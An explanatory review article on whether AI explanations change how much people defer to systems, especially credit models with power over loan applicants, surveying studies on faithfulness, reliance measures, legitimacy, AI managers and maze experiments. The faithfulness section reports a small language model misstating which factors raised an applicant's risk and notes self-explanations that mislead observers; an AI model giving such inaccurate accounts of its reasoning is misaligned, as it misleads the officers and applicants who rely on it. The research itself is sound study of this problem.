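# AI explanations and user trust: do people defer more to a system with power over them when it explains itself?

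## What counts as an explanation, as deference and as power

Many AI systems give an explanation with their output, meaning information about why or how they reached it. A credit-scoring model may come with a list of the factors that lowered an applicant's score, and a chatbot may show several paragraphs of working before its answer. Researchers in explainable AI build such explanations largely in the hope that seeing a system's reasons will help people trust it when it deserves trust and catch its errors.

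An explanation might raise someone's opinion of a system, make that person follow it more often, or make that person better at spotting its mistakes, and any of these can happen without the others. It also matters whether the person can set the system's output aside. Doctors, judges and loan officers usually can, but people whose loan, benefit or visa depends on the output usually cannot. Few experiments vary both the explanation and the system's power, so it helps to check which of the two each study varied and whether it measured what people thought or what they did.

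### One refused loan from two sides

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-scoring system using a public set of 32,581 consumer loans. They tested it on an application from a 34-year-old tenant who earns $92,000 a year and asks to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system estimated a 94% probability of default. Suppose a bank uses this system and refuses the loan.

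At the bank, a loan officer sees the score and could approve the loan anyway. The officer is an advised user, someone who receives the system's output and can overrule it. The applicant is a decision subject, someone the system decides about who cannot overrule it. The applicant can accept the refusal or challenge it by complaining, correcting the data or appealing. The officer can overrule a mistake in a few minutes, but challenging one may take the applicant months.

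The officer and the applicant also need different things from an explanation. The officer mostly needs help judging whether this score is wrong. For the applicant, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out three aims: to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. An explanation can serve one of these aims and fail the others, as when it tells a wrongly rejected applicant how to qualify next year but gives no grounds for contesting the decision.

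Applicants have some legal claim to reasons. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act govern notices of adverse decisions and the reasons given for some credit decisions, as *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) notes. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act provides a right to clear and meaningful explanations in certain circumstances. These provisions don't settle what form an explanation should take, and the forms differ a good deal.

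### Five ways to explain the refusal

The most common form is a list of important features, where a feature is one item of input such as income or age. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the winnings are the gap between this applicant's score and the average score, and the players are the applicant's features. Each feature gets a share, positive if it raised the estimated risk and negative if it lowered it, and the shares add up to the gap. LIME, a rival method, makes many small changes to the application, records how the score moves, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Pratama and Tseng combined the two. For the 34-year-old, the size of the loan raised the estimated risk most, at +0.33, roughly three times the next largest factor. The venture purpose (−0.07), the income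 (−0.06) and the applicant's age (−0.01) each lowered it slightly.

That list is local: it concerns one applicant. Some studies instead show people a global list, which describes the model as a whole. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) gave participants in one condition of a lending experiment importance weights that summed to 100%. Such weights show which factors matter in general, but not why a particular loan failed.

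A decision rule has an if-then-else form and marks the boundary between two outcomes. An invented rule for our applicant might be "if the loan exceeds 60% of yearly income and the applicant rents, refuse; otherwise approve." If the system consists of a few such rules, the explanation is the decision procedure. For a large model, somebody has to fit a rule that approximates its decisions, and the approximation can be poor in the unusual cases where people most want an explanation.

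A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision, ideally the smallest one. In Wachter and colleagues' example, an applicant who earned £30,000 would have received the loan at £45,000. In their general form, the system returned score p because certain variables had values v₁, v₂, …, and it would have returned score p′ if those variables had taken other values while everything else stayed constant. Our applicant might learn that the bank would have lent $40,000 (another invented figure). There is usually more than one way to reverse a decision, so somebody has to choose which counterfactual to show. The choice matters because a person can act on some changes, such as asking for a smaller loan, but not on others, such as being five years older.

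Post-hoc text is prose that explains a decision and is written after it, now often by a language model. Strictly, "post-hoc" describes only the timing, and feature lists and counterfactuals are usually post-hoc too. Prose adds fluency, which matters because applicants and most loan officers do not read vectors of signed numbers.

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model generates before its final answer. If the bank used a language model to judge the application, the trace might list the size of the request, a full year's income, as a reason to refuse and the clean repayment record as a reason to approve, then end with the conclusion that the bank should refuse. Because the trace comes first, it can influence the answer, unlike text written afterwards, though it may not have done so in a given case.

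### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. It can be clear, plausible and courteous without being faithful, and the reader can't easily tell whether it is faithful.

Pratama and Tseng passed the top factors for their applicant to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters and told it to explain the result in two or three sentences. The text was fluent and gave the correct risk level. But it listed age, income and the venture purpose as reasons for the high risk, when all three lowered it according to the system's own figures, and it left out the size of the loan. An officer who read it would check the wrong lines of the file, and the applicant would get no hint that asking for less might help. This is one audited case from a very small model, and Pratama and Tseng don't estimate how often such failures happen. It does show that giving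 a model the right facts doesn't guarantee a faithful account of them.

They propose checking automatically that every factor such text names was on the list supplied to the model, that every direction it states matches the sign of the figure, and that the largest factor appears. These checks are sensible and easy to run, but passing them would show only that the text matches the list, which is itself an estimate. On this same credit system, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but their rankings differed considerably (rank correlation 0.43, not statistically significant). LIME's first-ranked feature came eleventh under SHAP.

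Researchers disagree about how faithfully language models explain their own answers. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) both test this on financial data by comparing the factors a model names with the factors that measurably move its output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection, and that existing tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions that do not hold for them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tests whether explanations help an observer predict the model's behaviour, and finds that they do. The explanations included information that the observer could not have worked out from the model's inputs and outputs, though some badly misled the observer. Self-explanations can therefore be informative on average and still wrong in a particular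 case, which is a problem for a loan officer who sees one file at a time.

People can also misread a faithful explanation. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank. A lender refuses her a loan and tells her, correctly, that raising her balance to $14,000 would reverse the decision. She finds a way to earn $5,000 more a year, saves it, and plans to reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a higher income won't hurt her application and that the suggestion will still hold when she is two years older. Both assumptions may be safe with a simple model, but either can fail with a random forest (a model that pools the votes of many decision trees), because the boundary between approval and refusal can be jagged. She can't tell which kind of model the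 lender uses, and Günther and colleagues want the lender to supply that information with the explanation.

### From trustworthiness to deference

Everyday talk about "trusting AI" mixes up four concepts. Trustworthiness is how able, honest and well-meaning the system and the institution behind it really are. Perceived trustworthiness is how able, honest and well-meaning people judge them to be, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) adopts a definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Deference is the behaviour of following advice, or accepting a decision, because the system gave it.

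Each can be present without the next. A credit model might be accurate and its explanations faithful while applicants who remember a scandal at another bank rate it as rigged. A loan officer might give the system the highest ratings for competence and honesty in a survey, yet be unwilling to make herself vulnerable to it by letting it decide loans for which she answers personally. An officer who does trust the system may still overrule it on a particular file because she has just seen a signed contract, unavailable to the model, that doubles the applicant's income.

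Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list motives for relying that have little to do with trust, such as saving time and reducing workload. In the extreme case, a refused applicant who thinks the score is nonsense but cannot afford to dispute it will go along with it, which looks the same from outside as being convinced.

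In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on a system correlated at 0.425 with how often they took its recommendation, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation in what they did. Some studies measure something between opinion and behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), for example, uses "intended reliance", the stated willingness to rely on a system in later tasks. A study that reports that explanations increased trust may therefore have measured a rating, a stated intention or an action, and ratings are fairly weak evidence of how people act.

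### Power and status

Power is control over outcomes that another person values, such as a loan, a wage or a visa. Status is the respect that a person or system receives. Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinction in *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, defining status as respect or admiration and power as actual control over resources.

A system has power over people when it controls something they want, and status when they admire it. The credit model has power over applicants even if they all despise it, while a chess engine that grandmasters admire has status but controls nothing in their lives. Someone might go along with a system that explains itself for at least two reasons. The explanation may make the system look more expert, which raises its status. Or the person may depend on the system for something and think it unwise to argue, which is a response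 to its power and might have happened without any explanation. Giving a system an impressive title in an experiment varies its status, but to vary its power, the experimenter has to give it control over something the participant wants.

Jago and colleagues did the latter in one of their five studies, where a program built on the language model GPT-3 gave people instructions, feedback and monetary incentives during a creative task. Participants rated the status of people under the algorithm lower than that of people under human management. The researchers did not measure the status of the algorithm itself.

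Power is also a relation between a particular system and a particular person, and it comes in degrees. The credit model has power over the applicant but very little over the officer, as long as the bank leaves the officer free to disagree. An effective appeals process reduces the model's power over the applicant. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it increases that power, even if the bank's rules require human judgement.

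### Measuring deference in people who can overrule

When a system advises users, researchers can compare each recommendation with the user's final decision. The advice is right or wrong, and the user follows or rejects it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) starts from these four possible outcomes. Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice both lead to correct decisions. Rejecting right advice is under-reliance, and following wrong advice is over-reliance.

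This gives two summary figures, accuracy and sensitivity. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. Sensitivity is the rate at which people follow right advice minus the rate at which they follow wrong advice. It is zero for someone who cannot tell good advice from bad, and so follows both equally often, and 100 percentage points for someone who always can.

An invented example shows how the two can differ. Loan officers receive 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 70 right and 30 wrong. They work without explanations, then with explanation A, then with explanation B. The last row adds an officer who accepts every recommendation without looking.

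| Invented example | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct final answers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 49 of 70 (70%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 64 | 20 points |
| Explanation A | 56 of 70 (80%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 68 | 20 points |
| Explanation B | 49 of 70 (70%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 70 | 40 points |
| Following everything | 70 of 70 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 70 | 0 points |

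Without explanations, the officers follow 49 pieces of right advice and reject 15 pieces of wrong advice, so 64 answers are correct. With explanation A, they follow more advice of both kinds. They gain seven correct answers on the right advice and lose three on the wrong advice, for a total of 68, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell right advice from wrong, does not change. With explanation B, they follow as much right advice as they did without explanations but only 9 pieces of wrong advice instead of 15, which doubles their sensitivity.

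Judged by accuracy alone, both explanations work, and B works slightly better. Accuracy rose under A because the system is right more often than not. If p is the share of advice that is right, h the rate of following right advice and f the rate of following wrong advice, then

accuracy = p·h + (1 − p)·(1 − f).

If an explanation raises h and f by the same amount d, accuracy changes by (2p − 1)·d. With p at 0.7 and d at 0.1, that is four more correct answers in a hundred, even though nobody's judgement has improved. If the system were right only 40% of the time, the same explanation would lead to two fewer correct answers in a hundred. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an effect similar to that of explanation A. Its explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points without measurably improving people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect.

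In the bottom row of the table, an officer who follows everything shows no discernment but gets 70 answers right, exactly as many as the officers with explanation B. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to discernment, and the total amount of agreement is no better. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a person who follows exactly 70% of the advice from a system with 70% accuracy can finish anywhere between 40% and 100% correct, depending on which advice they follow. Accuracy is still the most widely used measure in the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 of which report it.

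There is a subtler trouble with counting how often people "follow" a system. Deference means following advice because the system gave it, and an officer who had already decided to refuse the loan is not deferring when the system recommends refusal. For this reason many experiments have people answer alone, then see the advice, then answer again. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain why only the disagreements count: where person and system agree from the start, nobody can say whether the person relied on the system. The standard two-part measure of appropriate reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, therefore uses two ratios, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas:

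- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was at first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was at first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Both equal 1 for someone who always yields when they should and never when they should not.

In the invented example, suppose the officers would get 60 of the 100 loans right by themselves. They start out wrong on 35 of the 70 loans where the advice is right, and start out right on 25 of the 30 where it is wrong. Suppose also that they never abandon an answer the system agrees with. Without explanations, they switch correctly in 14 of the 35 cases (0.40) and keep their correct answer in 15 of the 25 (0.60). Explanation A raises the first ratio to 0.60 but lowers the second to 0.48, a harm that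 the accuracy figure hid. Explanation B leaves the first at 0.40 and raises the second to 0.84. The example also shows that following a recommendation is not always deference, since 40 of the 64 recommendations the officers followed without an explanation matched what they already thought.

Asking people to answer before they see the advice doesn't match how most offices work, and people may stick to their first answer because they have just committed to it. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study the case where the advice arrives with the task. That is closer to a real loan desk, but researchers can't clearly tell whether someone deferred to the advice or happened to agree with it.

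The usual definition of appropriate reliance is following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this judges people by something they could not have known. For example, a loan officer might get 60 loans in 100 right alone and use a system that gets 70 right, with no way to tell which of its recommendations are wrong. The officer should follow the system every time, but the usual definition would count 30 of those decisions as over-reliance.

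Their alternative compares people with an ideal reasoner who has the same information, and divides the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions, given how often people follow it. The floor is the score of the person or the system alone, whichever is higher. Although explanation B doubled sensitivity, by this standard it only brought the officers up to the floor of 70.

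They add in a footnote that an ideal reasoner who already has the application and the recommendation learns nothing from an explanation drawn entirely from those two. Such explanations can help only because real people have limited time and attention. It is therefore an empirical question whether a given explanation makes the advice easier to check or just makes checking feel unnecessary.

### Measuring deference in people who cannot overrule

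None of these measures applies directly to the applicant, who has no final answer to give. Researchers can instead observe whether the applicant accepts the refusal, complains, asks for a correction or appeals. They can also ask whether the applicant thinks the decision is fair, but that measures opinion, and people can think a decision is unfair without contesting it.

Acceptance alone is a poor indicator of deference. An applicant may let a refusal stand because the explanation was convincing, because the appeal form was long, because another bank approved the loan, or because nobody told them they could appeal. Only the first is deference, so to isolate it, a study needs to vary the explanation while keeping the appeal equally easy to find and complete.

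A fall in appeals is just as ambiguous. If appeals drop by a third after the bank starts giving reasons, applicants with hopeless cases may have realized they would lose, or applicants with good cases may have been talked out of appealing. Telling these apart requires a counterpart to sensitivity: the rate at which people challenge wrong decisions minus the rate at which they challenge right ones. Explanations that inform people should widen this gap, while explanations that only persuade them should lower both rates and leave the gap the same or smaller.

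To compute the gap, a researcher must know which decisions were wrong. This is hard with real loans because, as Jakubik and colleagues observe, the true outcome is visible only for the option somebody chose. A bank eventually learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the 34-year-old it refused would have. A researcher can instead audit refusals for errors in the data, which catches only one kind of mistake, or run an experiment with planted errors, in which the loan is usually imaginary.

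## How a system's power changes the way people judge it

Suppose the bank stops using its credit model to advise loan officers and lets it decide applications alone. The model's power over applicants grows, but the model, the data and the list of factors given with each refusal stay the same. Does an applicant now think better or worse of the model?

*Examining the effects of power status of an explainable artificial intelligence system* (Ha, Sah and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment that comes closest to this question. 500 participants read a scenario about using an AI system that explains its predictions. The system had higher power in some participants' scenarios and lower power in others'. All participants then rated the system on measures from attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain the causes of behavior.

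### Stable causes and intended ones

Attribution theory deals with how people decide why something happened. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* traces it to Fritz Heider, who argued in 1958 that ordinary people act as naive psychologists, inferring hidden causes from the behaviour they observe. The theory divides causes into internal ones, such as a bad temper, and external ones, such as a bad day. Later theorists, chiefly Bernard Weiner, also considered whether a cause is stable, so that the same result will probably come again, and whether somebody could have controlled it intentionally.

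A pupil who fails a maths exam might blame low ability, which is a stable cause she can't control, or lack of effort, which is an unstable cause she can control. Macmillan's *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World* describes a 1975 study by Carol Dweck in which boys tended to blame poor maths results on lack of effort or a bad teacher, while girls tended to blame lack of ability. Dweck reasoned that this made the girls more likely to give up.

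The same questions apply to a refused loan. An applicant who thinks the result is stable expects the same score if she applies again tomorrow with the same file. If she thinks it is controllable by intention, she believes that the system or the bank behind it could have chosen a different result.

Psychologists connected power with intention long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In experiments that John Thibaut and Henry Riecken published in 1955, a participant asked two people for help, one of high rank and one of low rank, and both agreed. Participants tended to think that the high-ranking person had agreed freely and that the low-ranking person had given in to pressure. The experiments varied rank rather than power directly, but participants inferred from rank who could easily have refused, and concluded that this person had meant to help.

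That inference counts against powerful people when the act is a bad one. *Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power* reports four preregistered studies with 2,744 participants, which separate control over one's own resources from control over other people's. When the researchers made a person seem to have more of each kind of control, participants expected more immoral conduct, saw a transgression as more intentional and recommended harsher punishment. These studies concern people, but Ha and colleagues asked whether power similarly affects judgements of a machine.

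### From more power to less confidence

Ha and colleagues found that participants who read about the more powerful system saw its outputs as more controllable by intention. Participants were also more confident in the system's ability when they saw its outputs as more stable and less controllable.

Higher power increases perceived controllability, which in turn lowers confidence in the system's ability. Along this path, more power therefore leads to less confidence. With invented numbers, if higher power raised perceived controllability by 0.5 points on a rating scale, and each extra point of controllability lowered confidence by 0.3 points, then higher power would lower confidence by 0.15 points (0.5 × 0.3).

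One plausible explanation for this result is that people trust a measurement less when someone can control it, even though control usually sounds like a sign of competence. People rely on a thermometer partly because nobody can choose its reading. If a bank could get whatever score it liked from its model, the score would reflect the bank's wishes more than the applicant's prospects. The experiment did not test this explanation against others.

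The second step also depended on how far participants anthropomorphised the system, that is, saw it as human-like. We would expect some such dependence. In a person, deliberate control can be evidence of skill, as when a surgeon chooses where to cut, or of bias, as when a referee favours the home side. In an instrument, it mostly looks like tampering. So *b* varies between participants, and so does how much the system's power lowers their confidence. If *b* were −0.5 for one participant and −0.1 for another, the same half-point rise in controllability would lower the first participant's confidence by 0.25 points and the second's by 0.05.

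The evidence is stronger for the first step than for the second. Ha and colleagues assigned the level of power, so they can say that power caused the difference in perceived controllability. They did not assign perceived controllability, so the second step could run in the opposite direction. Participants who already thought the system was good may for that reason have seen its outputs as beyond anyone's control. Power might also raise confidence by another route, for instance if people assume that nobody would put a poor system in charge. The total effect is the sum of all the routes, so it could be positive even though this one is negative.

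There is a further gap between this experiment and the question of whether explanation works differently when it comes from a powerful system. To answer that, a researcher needs four groups: high power with and without an explanation, and low power with and without one. If E stands for the average response with an explanation and N for the response without, the quantity of interest is

(E − N at high power) − (E − N at low power).

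Ha and colleagues varied the system's power but gave every participant a scenario in which the system explained itself. Their experiment can show how power affects people's view of such a system, but without a comparison group that got no explanation, it can't show whether the explanation had any effect. It also measured only opinion, since participants imagined using the system and then gave ratings. They had no loan or wage at stake and didn't have to decide whether to obey.

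### Dependence and legitimacy

People judge not only an authority's ability but also whether it has the right to decide, which psychologists call perceived legitimacy. Having power over people may make an authority seem more legitimate to them. Van der Toorn, Tyler and Jost (2011), in *More than fair*, argue that people see an authority as more legitimate because they depend on it. They draw on system-justification theory, which holds that people want to believe the arrangements they live under are fair, and that they want this more when they depend on those arrangements.

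In three field studies, in educational, political and legal settings, people who depended more on an authority expressed more trust in it and more deference to it. This correlation could arise because people choose to depend on authorities they already respect, so two experiments assigned participants to high or low dependence. The highly dependent participants saw the authority as more legitimate and went along more readily with additional requests. They also judged their own outcomes more favourably, although the outcomes were identical in the two conditions.

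*A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015) found that, in a representative sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job financially saw their supervisor as more legitimate. In two further experiments, the researchers made participants feel powerless. These participants justified the social system more, even when they read explanations of race, class and gender disparities that challenged the system. However, those explanations were about society, not reasons an authority gave for its own decision.

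If the theory applied to AI, an applicant with only one possible lender would think better of that lender's model than an applicant with five options would, if both were refused and given the same reasons. None of these studies involved an AI system, and the theory has problems even when applied to human authorities.

Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, tested whether depending on a government changes how people judge it. They had 2,677 students in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia each read one of 16 versions of a story about a flood and a government that hands out aid. In the high-dependence versions, the flood damaged the home of the student's family and left them short of food and other essentials. In the low-dependence versions, the family lost only a car they used at weekends. The versions also differed in whether the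 government listened to victims, shared aid fairly, and gave any to the student's family. Students then rated the government's legitimacy from 1 to 7.

Dependence lowered legitimacy from 3.97 to 3.74. The drop appeared in the Netherlands, Ukraine and Russia, but dependence had no effect in France and Poland. The effect was also small compared with those of listening to victims, which raised legitimacy from 3.55 to 4.17, and sharing aid fairly, which raised it from 3.41 to 4.31.

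Mazepus and van Leeuwen conclude that dependence either has no relation to legitimacy or has one only in North America and in certain contexts. They acknowledge weaknesses in their own test. Students read about a flood instead of needing help themselves, and some may have thought that a lost car was a matter for an insurance company. In that test, dependence lowered legitimacy only when the family in the story received no aid. A person who badly needs a loan and is refused is in a similar position, and it is an open question whether dependence helps or hurts the authority's standing with that person.

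This does not contradict Ha and colleagues, because legitimacy and ability are different judgements. An applicant can believe that the bank has the right to decide what to do with its own money and also that its model produces whatever result the bank wants.

### Titles and rank

Companies give their chatbots job titles, often for marketing reasons. Yanit (2025) observes in *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?* that two therapy chatbots with nearly identical functions are called "coach" and "psychologist". Such a title changes a system's status but not its power.

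Earlier research suggested that people judge a system more favorably when it has a grander title. Yanit cites Jeon (2022), who found that people saw an AI "customer service manager" as more expert and likeable than a "representative" and were more willing to follow its recommendations. Sundar and colleagues (2017) found that people were more socially attracted to a "companion" robot than to an "assistant" robot.

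For everyday tasks and tutoring, Yanit's own studies, each with about 300 participants, found that a higher title made the AI seem more human-like and therefore more competent, which made people more willing to use it. The pattern reversed for credit management, which participants in a pretest had rated the most critical of four tasks. The higher-status AI seemed less human-like and less competent, and people preferred the assistant. Yanit's explanation is that people who feel vulnerable look for a helper, and that they defend their own standing against a machine that outranks them by seeing it as more machine-like.

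The reversal is interesting because AI systems do hold power over people in credit decisions. But Yanit tested each level of criticality in a separate study with its own scenario, so something other than criticality may have produced the reversal. Participants also reported how willing they would be to use the service, a choice applicants don't have when their bank has already installed the system.

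Robotics researchers have more often measured whether people comply, and their results conflict. Saunderson and Nejat had participants answer a question, hear a robot's suggestion and answer again. The robot was more persuasive when they presented it as a peer than as an authority, which they had not expected, Popular Science reported in *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* But Hou, Lee and Jung (2023), in *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?*, report that robots in power can influence decisions more than humans do. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews this literature and calls the results on robot authority mixed. One experiment it cites found that people were less likely to comply with punishments when a robot administered them, and that they may not accept a robot's authority to punish at all.

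Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, think legitimacy explains the conflict. They ran three preregistered experiments in which 431 participants decided how to allocate resources in an online task. A robot or human leader controlled the final decision and participants' bonuses. In the first two experiments, participants received a justification for the leader's position, signs that it was unjustified, or no explanation. The justifications concerned the leader's competence and how fairly it had been appointed. Participants complied more with a robot whose power looked legitimate than with one whose power did not. In the third experiment, participants formed their own view of the leader's legitimacy. They saw a robot leader as less legitimate than a human one and complied with it less, and the difference in perceived legitimacy statistically accounted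 for the difference in compliance.

This design is unusual because it varies power and a kind of explanation together, and measures behaviour. But the explanation covers why the robot is in charge, not why it made a particular decision. A bank would give the first kind of explanation if it announced that independent auditors had approved its model, and the second if it told an applicant that it refused her loan because the amount was too large for her income. The first kind could well make people more compliant without helping them spot mistakes. Cao and colleagues also used a virtual robot and a fairly weak manipulation of legitimacy, so a strong justification could have a larger effect.

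People can also obey a powerful machine without thinking well of it. Karli, Cao and Huang studied how a robot's power affects its ability to regain trust after an error. In their example, a participant cooking under a supervisor robot notices that the robot has made a mistake, wonders aloud whether the ingredient is wrong, checks the recipe, and puts the ingredient in the pot anyway.

### Pay under an AI manager

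In most of these studies, participants had little to lose. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, gave the machine control over money. They recruited 382 players as workers in the video game Minecraft. Each worker had three ten-minute rounds, and the task in each was to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid a bonus of nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Workers could not overrule the rating, so they were decision subjects in a small way.

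Dong and colleagues randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of manager. Two kinds were human players who had done well in training, either acting alone or with a recommendation from an AI. The other two were AI programs. One was a rule-based system that judged how quickly workers progressed through the steps towards a pickaxe, and the other was a decision-tree model trained on crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos. Workers had rated their own skill beforehand on the same three levels.

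| Source of rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average bonus per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' own view | 8% | 61% | 31% | about 28¢, had it set their pay |
| Human manager | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26¢ |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than human managers, but workers rated its evaluations as equally fair. The estimated difference in fairness ratings was almost zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.33. Dong and colleagues also found no credible evidence that motivation fell. The decision-tree AI paid about 60% less, and workers' fairness ratings and motivation both dropped.

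Part of the explanation is how workers reacted to disappointing ratings. When human managers rated them, workers judged ratings that matched their own view of their skill to be fairer than lower ones, and higher ratings to be fairer still. Under the rule-based AI, these differences shrank by more than half. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see an algorithm's decisions as more objective and less intentional, so they are less likely to see a low rating as disrespectful. When a human manager delivered ratings with the AI's advice, workers again judged disappointing ratings to be less fair, which fits that explanation.

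Workers' expectations may also explain some of the result. The rule-based AI rated 88% of workers' rounds intermediate, and 61% of workers had already rated themselves intermediate, so many got the rating they expected. The AI saved money mainly by almost never rating anyone advanced, and Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that it rated workers below their self-assessment more often than human managers did. The 40% cut is relative to what other workers earned under human managers, so a worker who never sees those wages has no reason to resent it.

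The word "tolerate" in the title also needs care, because the experiment could not show whether workers would have protested. They could not appeal or talk to one another or to their manager. The money was real, but workers rated fairness and motivation on questionnaires. The finding on motivation is weaker than a simple contrast between the two AI systems suggests. The estimated change was −0.07 under the rule-based AI and −0.14 under the decision-tree AI, and the confidence intervals mostly overlap, so it is quite possible that the rule-based AI also reduced motivation slightly.

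Together with Ha and colleagues' work, the experiment suggests that perceived intention is worth measuring in both settings. If workers forgive an AI manager because its ratings don't seem intended, and if more power makes a system's outputs seem more intended, then workers might forgive an AI manager less as its power grows. Dong and colleagues couldn't check this, because they varied whether the manager was a human or an AI but gave both the same power over bonuses.

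Dong and colleagues also did not vary how much the AI managers explained. Workers saw a rating and a bonus without the reasons for them, and at the end they had to guess what standards their manager had applied. Both AI managers appeared as the same robot with the same label, "Your manager is an AI program", so neither labels nor explanations can account for why workers accepted one and not the other. The researchers think the cause was how deep the second system's cuts were, something in the logic of its ratings, or both.

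## When explanations help people notice wrong advice

Unlike the Minecraft workers, who could do nothing about a wrong rating, a loan officer can overrule a wrong recommendation, but only after noticing that it is wrong. The best argument that explanations help people notice is that they can reduce the effort of checking. Some answers take a long time to work out but little time to check once somebody points to the right evidence. If checking an answer with an explanation takes less effort than working it out alone, people should check more often and catch more mistakes.

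### Costs and benefits in a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) developed and tested this argument in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance, and researchers often blamed cognitive biases. Vasconcelos and colleagues used the idea from behavioural economics that people weigh mental effort against its rewards. They proposed that a person with an AI adviser chooses, not always consciously, between doing the task alone, checking the system's answer and accepting it unchecked.

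They set this out in words, but a simple version in symbols is useful. Let q be the chance that the advice is wrong, L the loss from following wrong advice, and c the cost of checking. Checking is worth the effort when

c < q·L,

provided that it also costs less than doing the task alone. Without an explanation, the only way to check is often to redo the task. If the task is easy, that costs little and an explanation saves almost nothing. If the task is hard, a good explanation can save a lot. But if the explanation takes as much effort to follow as the task itself, it changes nothing, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that this was true of many earlier experiments.

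They tested the idea with mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In the first study, 340 participants worked on mazes of 10 × 10 (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard) squares. Without the path, they over-relied more in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. Adding the path made no difference in the easy mazes, as predicted, and reduced over-reliance in the hard ones. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes. They did not find one, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

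The second study varied the explanation instead. Another 170 participants got the same path as a written list of directions (left, up, right and so on), which was complete and accurate but tedious to follow. They over-relied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who got no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the researchers made mistakes easy to see by turning the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but a real system that could mark its own mistakes this way could probably avoid them.

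Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the benefit of being right by paying 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they solved. Someone who expects one AI suggestion in five to be wrong would lose an average of 0.2 cents per maze by accepting suggestions unchecked at the lower rate, and 10 cents at the higher rate. Participants over-relied on the AI less at the higher rate. In a final study, 76 people could give up some of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for explanations that highlighted the path than for written directions.

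The lower over-reliance probably means that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just more suspicious of all the advice. Most of the advice was right, so general suspicion would have lowered their accuracy, but in the hard mazes the highlighted path raised it. Still, conditions were close to ideal because the whole problem was on the screen, the explanation covered every step, and every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw.

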